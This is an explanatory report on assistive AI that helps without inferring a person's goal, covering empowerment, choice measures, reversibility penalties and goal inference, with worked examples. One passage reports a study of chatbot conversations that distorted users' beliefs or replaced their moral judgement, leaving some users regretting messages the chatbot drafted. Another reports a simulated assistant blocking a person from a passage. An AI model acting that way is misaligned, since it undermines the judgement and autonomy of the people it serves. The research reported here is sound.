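# When helping without a model of the person's goal works better than inferring it

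## What does it mean to help someone without modelling their goal?

An assistant often has to act before it knows what a person wants. Examples include a wheelchair-mounted robot arm, a video site that picks the next clip, and a chatbot that completes code. The assistant can infer the goal from what the person does and then pursue it. Or it can help without modelling the goal, by doing things that would be useful whatever the goal is, such as keeping the person's options open, avoiding irreversible changes, or leaving the person in charge. Researchers have built both kinds of assistant and compared them in several fields.

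*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a drawing of a robot that operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. In one half of the drawing, the robot tries to infer the target, mistakes it for door B, and leaves the person stuck. In the other half, the robot works out which doors would let the person reach more places, without guessing the goal, and opens B and C. Opening door A would add nothing because the person doesn't fit through it, and neither would opening door D, because it leads to the same place as C. The person walks through C, but the same help would have worked just as well if the goal had been B.

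The second robot still needs to know how wide the person is and where door D leads, but it doesn't estimate which door the person prefers. The example also favours this robot, because opening a door uses no resources and an extra open door bothers nobody. If the robot could open only one door, B and C would score the same, and a robot that counts options would have to choose between them at random. A robot that guessed the person's goal correctly more than half the time would do better.

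### The principal and the inferred goal

An assistant's principal is the person or people it is there to help. The word comes from economics, where an employer is the principal and an employee the agent. Anyone else the assistant affects is a bystander. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the relation between principal and assistant as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, the rule that gives higher numbers to what the human likes better. Researchers now call this an assistance game. Because the reward is shared, the robot's best strategy includes learning what the human wants, and the human's includes teaching the robot.

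Robots usually learn what a person wants through goal inference. The robot starts with a probability for each goal on a list. After each action the person takes, it raises the probability of the goals that would have made that action likely and lowers the rest. This requires a model of how people act when they have a given goal. The standard model is a noisily rational person, who takes better actions more often than worse ones, with a fixed amount of randomness. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value for the goal and β sets the randomness. When β is near zero, the person almost always picks the best action, and as β grows very large, the choice becomes closer to random.

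Inverse reinforcement learning is a broader version of the same idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds, by trial and error, the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This report calls the result a learned goal model, and uses the same term for estimates based on orders, ratings or clicks. If a robot learns from someone's mornings that they want coffee, it should fetch them coffee, but a robot that adopted the learned reward function as its own would want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this flaw easily fixed.

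They thought a different flaw was harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the person acts as an expert would with no robot around. In their example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a person working alone would make two paperclips (worth 1.04) rather than one of each (worth 1). From this the robot learns only that θ is above 0.5. If all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, the robot's best choice is then 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to the person, while the mixed batch would have been worth 50. The person does better by making one of each, which gives up 0.04 but leads the robot to make the mixed batch. So what a robot should conclude from an action depends on whether the person was just doing the task or trying to inform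 the robot.

### Objectives that leave the goal out

A structural proxy is an objective that an assistant computes from what the person can do or undo, without estimating what the person wants. Most proxies in the literature belong to one of three families, which concern options, reversibility and user control.

The options family scores a situation by how many different futures the person could bring about. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two agents locked in two rooms, one of them with a key. The agent with the key has more options even if it never leaves. Giving a house guest a spare key helps in the same way, and the host doesn't need to know where the guest is going. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of help to good parenting, which equips a child to make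 choices without prescribing how the child's life should turn out. The main measure in this family is empowerment, roughly how much control a person's actions give them over what happens next.

Reversibility concerns the assistant's own effects on the world. A careful helper clearing a desk puts loose papers in a box rather than the recycling, because the owner can still throw them away later. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use the example of a vase on a robot's shortest path. Nobody told the robot to spare the vase, but a penalty on making states unreachable leads it to go around, because a broken vase can't be restored. Most of these methods are based on reachability, which is whether and how soon one state can lead to another.

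Methods in the user-control family leave decisions with the person. In the simplest form, the assistant carries out the person's latest order, which is what most people want from a coffee machine. Milli and colleagues also give the case of a driver who grabs the wheel because a self-driving car is going too fast in the snow. The car should yield to that driver but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident, and a rule of pure obedience cannot distinguish the two.

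These families can require opposite actions. If the owner of the desk tells the robot to shred a folder of old letters, a robot designed to obey would shred them, while one designed to keep its actions reversible would put them in the attic. Evidence for one structural proxy is therefore not evidence for the others. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine features of several proxies in a single objective, which relates a person's power to their ability to bring about any condition they might want.

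### How a learned goal model goes wrong

Imagine a robot in a retired man's kitchen. It has watched him make breakfast every weekday for a month, and its list of his possible goals includes tea, coffee and porridge. One morning he fills the kettle.

A robot that sees a man using a kettle may not be able to tell whether he wants tea or coffee. This is goal ambiguity, in which several goals fit the evidence about equally well. It may be resolved when he reaches for the teapot. If he wants a hot-water bottle and that isn't on the robot's list of possible goals, the problem is misspecification, which means that the robot's assumptions exclude the truth. Watching him for longer then only shifts probability among the wrong answers. The robot's assumptions about his behaviour may also be wrong. If he is half asleep and opens the wrong cupboard every other time, a robot that expects him to pick the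 right one will infer too much from his mistakes. Even if the list is complete and the robot usually infers his goals correctly, it may fail when his grandchildren come to stay, because it has only ever seen him alone. This is distribution shift, where the situations in use differ from those the model was learned from, and it can cause a goal model to fail even if the model is quite accurate on its original data.

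How long a person's goal stays ambiguous depends on the task. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour, and different behaviours may leave the same trace. If a hundred goals produce only two distinguishable behaviours, the robot can learn at most one bit about the goal, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, however long it watches.

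Ambiguity can also leave a person with no way to correct the robot. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) have a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the shape the human wants can only continue with a block at the side, while the other shape can continue at the side or on top. The human puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes the human always acts optimally, as if alone, this action is certain under the right shape and has a probability of one half under the wrong one. The robot's belief in the right shape therefore rises from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b started below one third, the result is still below one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape. A block on top would have made things worse, because only the wrong shape allows it. The paper's solution still infers the goal, but its robot expects the human to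 choose informative actions. For tasks of this kind, it identifies the goal in one step. Ambiguity alone is therefore a weak reason to drop goal inference, since better inference sometimes removes it.

The risk of misspecifying the goal model is a better reason to help without one, though structural proxies can be misspecified too. In Du and colleagues' simulated grid tests, the assistant assumed that the person could move into any free neighbouring square. An assistant that assumed the same of a wheelchair user in a house with steps would count options that person doesn't have.

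### Degrees of ignoring the goal

Few methods that researchers describe as goal-free ignore the goal completely. The grid version of Du and colleagues' method comes close, because it looks at where the person could end up and uses neither a list of goals nor a record of past behaviour.

Myers and colleagues' effective empowerment measures the control that people exert under their actual behaviour, whereas ordinary empowerment takes the maximum over everything they could do. They use actual behaviour partly because an assistant can only collect samples of what people really do. They also see an advantage in favouring states the person wants to reach over states in general. That is reasonable, but it means that the record of behaviour supplies evidence about what the person wants, even though no step of the algorithm estimates a goal. Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to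 Empower Humans*, rely on such a record more heavily. They train a writing and coding assistant on text that people produced without its help, and teach it to fill in the stretches that a language model finds easy to predict, so that the person can spend their effort on the decisions that matter. Although the assistant has no model of what the finished program is for, it has a very good model of what people tend to type next.

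Heitzig and Potham's objective needs a list of candidate goals and a model of how a person would pursue each one, but no belief about which goal the person actually has. A robot using it estimates how likely the person would be to succeed at each goal on the list, then adds up the estimates, giving extra weight to goals the person can reach reliably. This avoids the error of acting on a wrong guess about the person's goal, but the list or the model of people could still be wrong.

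Other methods keep a reward for the task. Krakovna and colleagues subtract their penalty from such a reward, because a robot with the penalty alone would never break an egg to make an omelette. Du and colleagues did something similar when they moved from the grid to real people. Twenty participants played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, with an automatic copilot. The copilot could not see the flags, but it earned reward for landing between them, had the player's last 20 inputs in memory, and had practised for 500 rounds with a simulated pilot who reacted slowly. Du and colleagues point out that this kind of training implicitly tries to infer the goal from the player's inputs. They compared copilots with and without an added bonus for the player's control, so the study supports adding a structural proxy to a task reward but cannot show that a proxy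 would do as well alone.

### What counts as doing better

Four measures recur in the comparisons: how often the person reaches the goal, how quickly they reach it, how bad the worst outcome is, and what the person thinks of the help.

The method that succeeds more often can also be slower. In one of the grid tests by Du and colleagues, goal inference with every square as a candidate goal got the person to the goal in 50 per cent of trials, while empowerment did so in all of them. Yet goal inference took 2.27 steps on average and empowerment took 4.8. These averages leave out failed trials, which favours goal inference because it failed more often. In those failures, the robot had pushed a heavy block onto the goal, and the person stood beside it until time ran out, with nothing moving. If we judge methods by their worst outcomes, a few extra steps matter much less than permanently losing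 the goal. How much weight to give the worst outcome depends on the setting. An occasional bad guess is tolerable in film recommendations but not when a robot is sorting someone's medicines.

Even an assistant with a perfect model of the goal can do badly if help is also judged by how much in control people feel. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer a robot arm to an object while sharing control with software. The more of the motion the software supplied, the shorter the arm's path was and the less the participants felt in control. The software knew the right object from the start, so the lost sense of control did not come from a wrong guess.

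Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, had people spear bites of food with a robot arm. Joystick control did worse than full autonomy on every objective measure. Participants still tended to prefer the joystick, though the difference in preference was not statistically significant. One participant explained that the autonomous arm was fastest and easiest but ignored the marshmallow they wanted. In the autonomous condition, the software chose the bite, and nobody had asked participants to name one. A trial therefore counted as a success if the arm speared the piece the software had chosen, even when the participant wanted a different one.

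The person's rating should not settle whether they were helped. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with the chatbot Claude that risked distorting a user's beliefs, replacing the user's moral judgement, or leading the user to act against their own values. In user feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues allow that some people may simply want to defer to the chatbot. But they also found users who had sent messages Claude drafted for them and later regretted it, one writing "it wasn't me". A rating collected at the end of the conversation would have missed that regret.

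## How can a person's options be measured without knowing the goal?

An assistant that tries to give a person more options needs a way to compare situations. The simplest is to count the actions the person can take. This works fairly well in some board games, such as Othello, where players do better on average when they keep more legal moves open. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv explain in *Empowerment* (2005) why it fails in general. One action can have different results on different occasions, and different actions can have the same result, as when every button on a remote control does nothing because the television is unplugged.

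A measure of a person's options should reflect how many different results the person can bring about, and how reliably. Klyubin and colleagues built one from two quantities in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If each outcome s has probability p(s), the entropy in bits is H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes 2 bits. If one of four outcomes has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, because guessing the likely outcome would nearly always be right.

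Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. For an action A and a resulting state S, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the result that remains for someone who already knows the action.

For example, a lift might serve two floors and have a passenger who presses each button half the time. Before the passenger presses anything, the destination is uncertain by 1 bit. In a working lift, the button determines the destination, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. If the lift ignores the buttons and picks a floor at random, the destination is just as uncertain at first, but pressing a button doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0. If the lift goes to the chosen floor nine times in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

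### Empowerment

A passenger who always presses the upper button creates a difficulty. Even in a working lift the mutual information is then 0, because there was never any uncertainty for the button to remove. To measure what the passenger could do, Klyubin and colleagues take the maximum over every possible way of choosing actions. The empowerment of a state s over n steps is

E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s),

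where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. Here the message is the action sequence, and the state n steps later is what comes out at the other end.

The distribution over actions that gives the maximum is used only to calculate empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that even an agent seeking empowerment doesn't act according to this distribution. So an assistant that computes a passenger's empowerment isn't predicting which button the passenger will press.

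When each action has only one possible result, knowing the action sequence removes all uncertainty about the end state, so H(S | A) is 0 and the mutual information equals H(S). If the person can reach k end states, H(S) is at most log₂ k, and it reaches that value when they are all equally likely. The person can make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each end state and choosing among those sequences uniformly at random. Empowerment is therefore log₂ k, the logarithm of the number of distinct states the person can reach. In this case it is closely related to the reachability measures used to penalize irreversible change.

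A second paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), works this out for an endless square grid. An agent can stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring squares at each step, so in n steps it can reach any of 2n² + 2n + 1 squares. That makes 5 squares after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. The 3,125 possible sequences of five actions lead to only 61 squares, so the empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits.

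Adding a box that won't move puts some squares out of reach, and five-step empowerment falls to as little as 5.86 bits near the box. If the agent can push the box, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because two walks that end on the same square may leave the box in different places. If the agent's sensor doesn't record where the box is, that increase disappears and empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the world is the same.

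Klyubin and colleagues had in mind an agent that measures its own empowerment, where it seems natural to count only what the agent perceives. Their example of an effect that wouldn't count is a neuron in your brain that you can make fire without noticing. An assistant that measures someone else's empowerment has no such natural boundary, so its designer has to decide which features of the world count as part of the result.

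The original definition also fixes all n actions in advance, as if the person walked through the house with closed eyes. In a closed-loop version, each action can depend on what has happened so far. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop version that also counts the whole path instead of only its end. When each action has only one possible result, their measure is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths, so two routes to the kitchen count as two options. Their measure is never lower than the original.

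Exact calculation soon takes much more computation as action sequences get longer. When the results of actions are uncertain, the standard tool is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly improves the distribution over action sequences until it reaches the maximum. But *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each extra step in a sequence multiplies the number of possible sequences by the number of actions. With five actions and twelve steps, there are already about 244 million sequences.

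### Counting end states and measuring their spread

It takes less computation to try only some of the sequences and see where they lead. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) introduced a sampling method of this kind for deterministic worlds. Du and colleagues used a similar method in their grid tests. They simulated 1,000 random sequences, noted where the person and the blocks ended up, and took the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes.

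A sample can miss options that take several correct moves in a row. If a person has five possible actions at each step and the far end of a corridor is ten steps away, a random sequence of ten actions gets there about once in 9.8 million tries. A thousand samples would almost certainly miss it, even though the person could walk there.

Counting distinct end positions doesn't work when positions are continuous, as in Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander game. Almost every simulated flight ends somewhere slightly different, so the count would be about the same as the number of flights. Du and colleagues instead measure how spread out the end positions are. From the current state, their program simulates ten flights with random actions and computes the variance of the lander's final positions, which is their average squared distance from the mean. The assistant receives this variance, multiplied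 by a small constant, as a bonus on top of its task reward.

Du and colleagues checked this proxy against the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum. Both were highest when the pendulum stood upright and low when it had too little energy to get there. This match is encouraging, but it covers only one system, and they left a rigorous study of the proxy to future work.

In other cases, variance and empowerment can rank two situations in opposite order. Suppose a person stands in a corridor and an assistant can bring about one of two situations. In the first, the person can end up 0 or 10 metres from the front door. In the second, they can end up 4, 5, 6 or 7 metres from it. Assume each action always has the same result and all end points within a situation are equally likely.

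| End points (metres) | Number | Bits | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 2 | 5.5 | 1.25 |

An assistant that maximises variance would choose the first situation, and one that maximises empowerment would choose the second. Neither choice is right in general, because the first situation is better for someone who wants to leave by the front door, while the second is better for someone who wants a book from one of four shelves in the middle.

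Both results also depend on how the designer describes a position. Changing the unit from metres to centimetres multiplies the variances by 10,000, so a variance bonus that was a small part of the assistant's reward could come to dominate it. The bits don't change with the unit, but they do depend on how finely the sensor divides the corridor. If it records only whether the person is between 0 and 4 metres, 4 and 8, or 8 and 12, all four end points of the second situation fall into the same stretch. The second situation then offers 0 bits and the first still offers 1, so the ranking by bits reverses.

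### Discrete and entropic choice

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn, just by watching a person, what that person can reach. They proposed three measures of the person's options, all based on the probability of each state n steps ahead, given how the person actually behaves.

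Discrete choice is the number of states with a probability above zero. Entropic choice is the entropy of the same distribution, and it cannot exceed the logarithm of discrete choice. The two differ most when a person has strong habits. Someone who could end up in any of four rooms but goes to the same one 97 per cent of the time has a discrete choice of 4 (2 bits) but an entropic choice of 0.24 bits. Immediate choice, the simplest of the three, covers only one step ahead and assumes that different actions lead to different states, so it is the entropy of the person's next action.

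In a small world, the assistant can compute discrete and entropic choice as follows:

1. It watches the person and records how often each state follows each other state. The resulting table, called a transition matrix, captures the person's habits and the rules of the environment together.
2. It gives the current state a probability of 1 and every other state 0.
3. It multiplies these probabilities by the matrix n times, which gives the probability of each state n steps later.
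4. It counts the states with a non-zero probability, or computes the entropy.

The state includes the assistant as well as the person, so an assistant that maximised the entropy of the whole state could raise its score by wandering about. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore hold the assistant's own actions fixed in the calculation. In their grid tests, they assume that the assistant stays where it is for the next n steps.

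If the person keeps to their usual behaviour, the mutual information between their actions and the end state equals entropic choice minus H(S | A), the part of the uncertainty that is due to chance. The two measures are equal when each action has only one possible result. Otherwise entropic choice is higher, because it includes the effects of chance. The lift that picks floors at random has an entropic choice of 1 bit, the same as a working lift, although the passenger has no control over where it goes.

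The variance proxy has the same flaw, which is why Du and colleagues state that it assumes noise is small and equal everywhere. Equal noise adds about the same amount to every score, so the ranking doesn't change. But if an assistant can steer someone from dry pavement onto ice, the variance of where they end up may rise while their control falls.

### Effective empowerment

Empowerment has the opposite weakness, because it counts options in full even if the person never uses them. Suppose a passenger in the working two-floor lift presses the upper button 99 times out of 100. Their empowerment is 1 bit, but their effective empowerment, the information their actual presses carry about where they end up, is only 0.08 bits. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the 1-bit maximum "potential empowerment". For the same actions and horizon, effective empowerment can't be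 higher than potential empowerment.

To train assistants with effective empowerment, Myers and colleagues look at the effect of a single action by the person on a state some way into the future. They choose how far ahead at random, from a geometric distribution with a parameter γ. When γ is 0.9, the average is ten steps, though about one draw in five is only one or two steps and a few are thirty or more. The score for the whole interaction is the expected value of

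Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the current state and s⁺ is the randomly chosen future state. Because of the sum, the assistant also gets credit for helping the person reach places where their later actions will matter. In grid tests, a version that maximised only the current step's score did far worse.

A score based on single actions is limited because, as *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* points out, an action can't carry more information than its entropy. Someone with five possible moves can score at most 2.32 bits in one step, and someone whose next move is easy to predict scores close to 0.

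To compute effective empowerment directly, an assistant would need the probability of every future state, both with and without knowledge of the person's action. That is hopeless when a state is, say, an image of a kitchen. Myers and colleagues estimate only the ratio between the two probabilities. They train three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation:

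- φ takes the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- φ′ takes the current state and the assistant's action, but not the person's.
- ψ takes a future state.

Each training example pairs a recorded moment with a state from later in the same recording. The networks learn to match each moment to its own future among all the futures in the batch. To score a pair, the training method multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It then adjusts the networks so that true pairs score high and false pairs score low. Researchers call this contrastive learning. The φ and φ′ networks are trained the same way, except that φ also takes the person's action as an input.

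After enough training, the match score between φ and a future state g approximates the logarithm of P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g), up to a constant. Here s is the current state, a_R is the assistant's action and a_H is the person's. For φ′ the score approximates the logarithm of P(g | s, a_R) / P(g), again up to a constant. When the program subtracts one from the other, P(g) cancels:

(φ − φ′) · ψ(g) ≈ log [P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g | s, a_R)] + constant.

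This difference is the assistant's reward. It is high when the actual future was much more likely given the person's actions than it was on average. The assistant learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the networks keep training on new recordings. The constant doesn't change which behaviour is best, at least if the assistant can't change how long the interaction lasts.

The unreliable lift shows that the reward averages out to the mutual information. The passenger presses each button half the time, and the lift goes to the chosen floor nine times in ten. When it does, that floor had a probability of 0.9 given the button and 0.5 without knowing the button, so the reward is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. When it goes to the wrong floor, the reward is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. The weighted average is 0.53 bits, as calculated before. An assistant that repaired the lift would raise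 this to 1 bit. For the lift that picks floors at random, both probabilities are 0.5, so the reward is always 0, even when the lift happens to reach the chosen floor.

Myers and colleagues' method, however, requires the assistant to observe the person's actions, which they list among its main limitations. A camera can record where someone walks but may miss which button they pressed. Discrete and entropic choice require observing only the states.

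Other recent work replaces single actions with skills, where a skill is a whole way of behaving, such as walking to the door. Ji and colleagues train an agent on many skills, along with a classifier that predicts from the agent's later states which skill it was using. If the classifier can distinguish many skills, the agent has many distinct futures available, and the result is a lower bound on potential empowerment. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) also measures information about skills, and uses the single-action quantity for most of the methods it compares against. Skills suit an agent that can practise by itself, but an assistant can't ask a person to run through hundreds of them to see what the person can do.

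### Assumptions about the person, the horizon and the state

None of these measures needs a list of goals, but each depends on other assumptions.

| Measure | The person | The horizon | The description of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Could choose any sequence of the listed actions | Fixed number of steps | Determines which results count as different |
| Variance of end states | Acts at random | Fixed number of steps | Needs meaningful distances, and little noise that is equal everywhere |
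| Discrete choice | Might take any action that has a non-zero probability | Fixed number of steps | Needs separate states to count |
| Entropic choice | Behaves as usual | Fixed number of steps | Determines which results count as different, including accidental ones |
| Effective empowerment | Behaves as usual, and the assistant observes the actions | Random, with an average set by γ | Is the same for person and assistant |

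Assistants often lack a model of how the person behaves. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) compares four measures: an estimate of empowerment, the variance proxy, discrete choice and entropic choice. All four were computed as if the user acted completely at random. On the open grid, this assumption changes the result only slightly. A random walker's position after two steps has an entropy of 3.54 bits, compared with an empowerment of log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits.

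Yang and colleagues' estimate is a lower bound on potential empowerment, because potential empowerment is a maximum over behaviours that include acting at random. They describe it as a lower bound on effective empowerment, but that isn't true in general. A user who always does the same thing has an effective empowerment of 0, and the estimate can be well above that. An assistant that uses the estimate will therefore value options the user never takes.

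With a poorly chosen horizon, an assistant can obstruct the person it is meant to help. In a 2021 grid test by Franzmeyer and colleagues, a simulated leader wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end passage. With a short horizon and a high weight on later steps, the assistant stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader could reach few squares from inside a dead end. A longer horizon fixed this. In another test, the assistant had to hold a door open, and it also succeeded with a long horizon and a high weight on later steps.

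Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' method on the same two tasks with every horizon from 1 to 12. The assistant opened the door in one task at horizons of 2 to 5 and stayed out of the way in the other at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked for both. They suspect that the method's estimate mixed the assistant's own options with the leader's. A designer who didn't already know what the leader wanted would have had no obvious reason to choose 2.

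How states are described matters at least as much. Suppose one control panel can open either of two doors, and another opens no doors but can turn a wall any of 1,000 colours. The first offers 1 bit of empowerment and the second almost 10. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large, so that an assistant that maximises empowerment may prefer an interface with many irrelevant settings to one that lets the person achieve every goal they might have. Heitzig and Potham's power measure avoids this by counting the goals the person could achieve rather than the states they could reach.

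The usual remedy is to leave out the irrelevant variables. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a matrix, called a sensor, that selects the parts of the state an agent seeks to control. In the survival game Crafter, Ji and colleagues count only what the agent is carrying. They leave out health, hunger and thirst, because an agent credited with control over its health has a reason to learn to lower it. The choice is sensible, but it relies on knowing that nobody wants to be less healthy. A designer who selects variables for a human user must likewise judge what that user might want.

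## Why would ignoring the goal ever work better?

In one of the grid tests by Du and colleagues, the goal-free assistant got the person to the goal every time, while the assistant that inferred the goal did so only half the time. In theory, ignoring the person's goal should never work better, because an assistant that infers goals can take every action a goal-free assistant can, including those that keep options open. If opening two doors is best, an assistant with a good enough model of the person will do so.

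### A correct model cannot lose

Suppose an assistant's starting probabilities for the possible goals are correct, its model of how people act on those goals is correct too, and it can compute as much as it likes. It observes some evidence o, works out the expected reward of every available action a, and takes the best one. A structural proxy would also choose some action, which we can call a′. But the assistant has already compared a′ with all the others, so

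max E[R(a) | o] ≥ E[R(a′) | o],

where the maximum runs over all actions. This holds for any evidence, so it also holds on average. The same argument works for longer interactions if we compare whole plans, and if the assistant correctly predicts how the person will respond to each plan.

The proxy can still do better in a single case. If a robot correctly estimates a 90 per cent chance that the person wants tea, and so makes tea, setting out both tea and coffee would have been better one morning in ten. The argument also requires R to cover everything the person cares about, including any wish to feel in control. An assistant that omits that wish has the wrong model, so the loss of control that Collier and colleagues measured isn't a counterexample.

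If a proxy does better on average, the goal-inferring assistant must have wrong assumptions, too much confidence in its guess, or too little computing power. Nobody has enough computing power to calculate exact probabilities for every reward function a person might have. But this doesn't always favour the proxy, since calculating empowerment exactly over long horizons also takes far too much computation.

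In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham justify avoiding beliefs about actual goals partly by citing arguments that human goals change, can't be identified from behaviour, and can never be predicted with certainty. These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but on their own they don't favour ignoring the goal, because a correct model would include the chance that the goal has changed and spread its probability over the goals it can't distinguish.

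### How accurate does the guess have to be?

The robot in the retired man's kitchen can either guess whether he wants tea or coffee and make that drink, or set out the teapot and the coffee jar and leave the rest to him. The right drink is worth 1 to him. The wrong drink is worth −L, because he has to pour it away and boil the kettle again. Setting out the teapot and the jar is worth v whichever drink he wants.

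If the robot's guess is right with probability p, making the drink is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than v only if

p > (v + L)/(1 + L).

When setting out both drinks is worth 0.6 and a wrong drink is worth −1, the robot must guess right more than 80 per cent of the time for guessing to work better. If a wrong drink is worth −4, this rises to 92 per cent.

| Cost of wrong help (L) | v = 0.2 | v = 0.6 | v = 0.9 |
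|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 9 | 92% | 96% | 99% |

If the robot were handing out medicine and a mistake had a payoff of −99, it would need to be right more than 99.6 per cent of the time, even with v at 0.6. The model favours the proxy in one respect, because it uses the same v for every goal, though a teapot, for example, is of little use to someone who wants a hot-water bottle.

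The robot can change its approach from morning to morning. Suppose L is 4 and v is 0.6. On half the mornings the evidence is clear and the robot's best guess is right 98 per cent of the time, and on the other half it is right 70 per cent of the time. Making a drink is worth 0.90 on a clear morning and −0.50 on an unclear one. A robot that always makes a drink averages 0.20, and one that always sets out both gets 0.60. A robot that makes a drink on clear mornings and sets out both on the others averages 0.75.

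A calibrated robot would switch like this without any special instruction. Calibrated means that when the robot gives goals a probability of 70 per cent, they turn out to be right 70 per cent of the time. On an unclear morning, it calculates that making a drink is worth −0.50 and setting out both is worth 0.60, so it sets out both. A robot that is 98 per cent sure every morning always makes a drink, expecting 0.90 but getting 0.20 on average. Comparing only this robot with one that always sets out both would make ignoring the goal look better, even though the calibrated robot does better than either.

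A robot can become overconfident about a person's goal simply by overestimating how reliably the person acts on it. Suppose the man is half asleep and opens the right cupboard only 60 per cent of the time, while the robot assumes 90 per cent. The robot starts out considering tea and coffee equally likely, and he opens the tea cupboard three times in a row. If each attempt is independent, the robot's probability for tea rises to 99.9 per cent, but the correct figure is 77 per cent. The robot makes tea, which is worth −0.14 on average, when another action would have been worth 0.60.

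### Wrong models of how people behave

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of behaviour can be disastrous for goal inference but usually isn't. They prove the disastrous case for tasks with continuous actions, such as pressing a pedal. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and for whom each demonstrated action was the most likely choice. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

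In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on a hidden value θ. People with a higher θ prefer higher numbers, so if someone picks 0.9, the robot infers that their θ is high. But suppose people with a θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the robot's model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is small enough, the model is still almost perfect overall, but the robot's inference about this person is completely wrong.

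Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the observed action. They also prove that the error is bounded if, roughly, raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant times the average difference between the assumed and actual behaviour, so a more accurate model of behaviour gives a tighter bound.

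Hong and colleagues' experiments support this. They simulated people who overestimated their control, were short-sighted or were still learning. They also recorded ten real players of Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the robot's model of these players became more realistic, its estimate of where they wanted to land improved, and the researchers found no sign that a small modelling error led to a terrible estimate. However, they measured errors in the inferred reward, not the harm from acting on it, and they point out that some environments amplify small errors. They also assumed the demonstrations were enough to identify the reward.

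*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that assuming the wrong kind of bias, by treating every person as noisily rational, harmed inference far more than the irrational behaviour itself did. In one grid, a simulated person who could see at most four steps ahead walked to a nearby reward because the better one was out of sight. The robot inferred that the nearby reward was not much smaller than the distant one, because a noisily rational person would have gone there only in that case.

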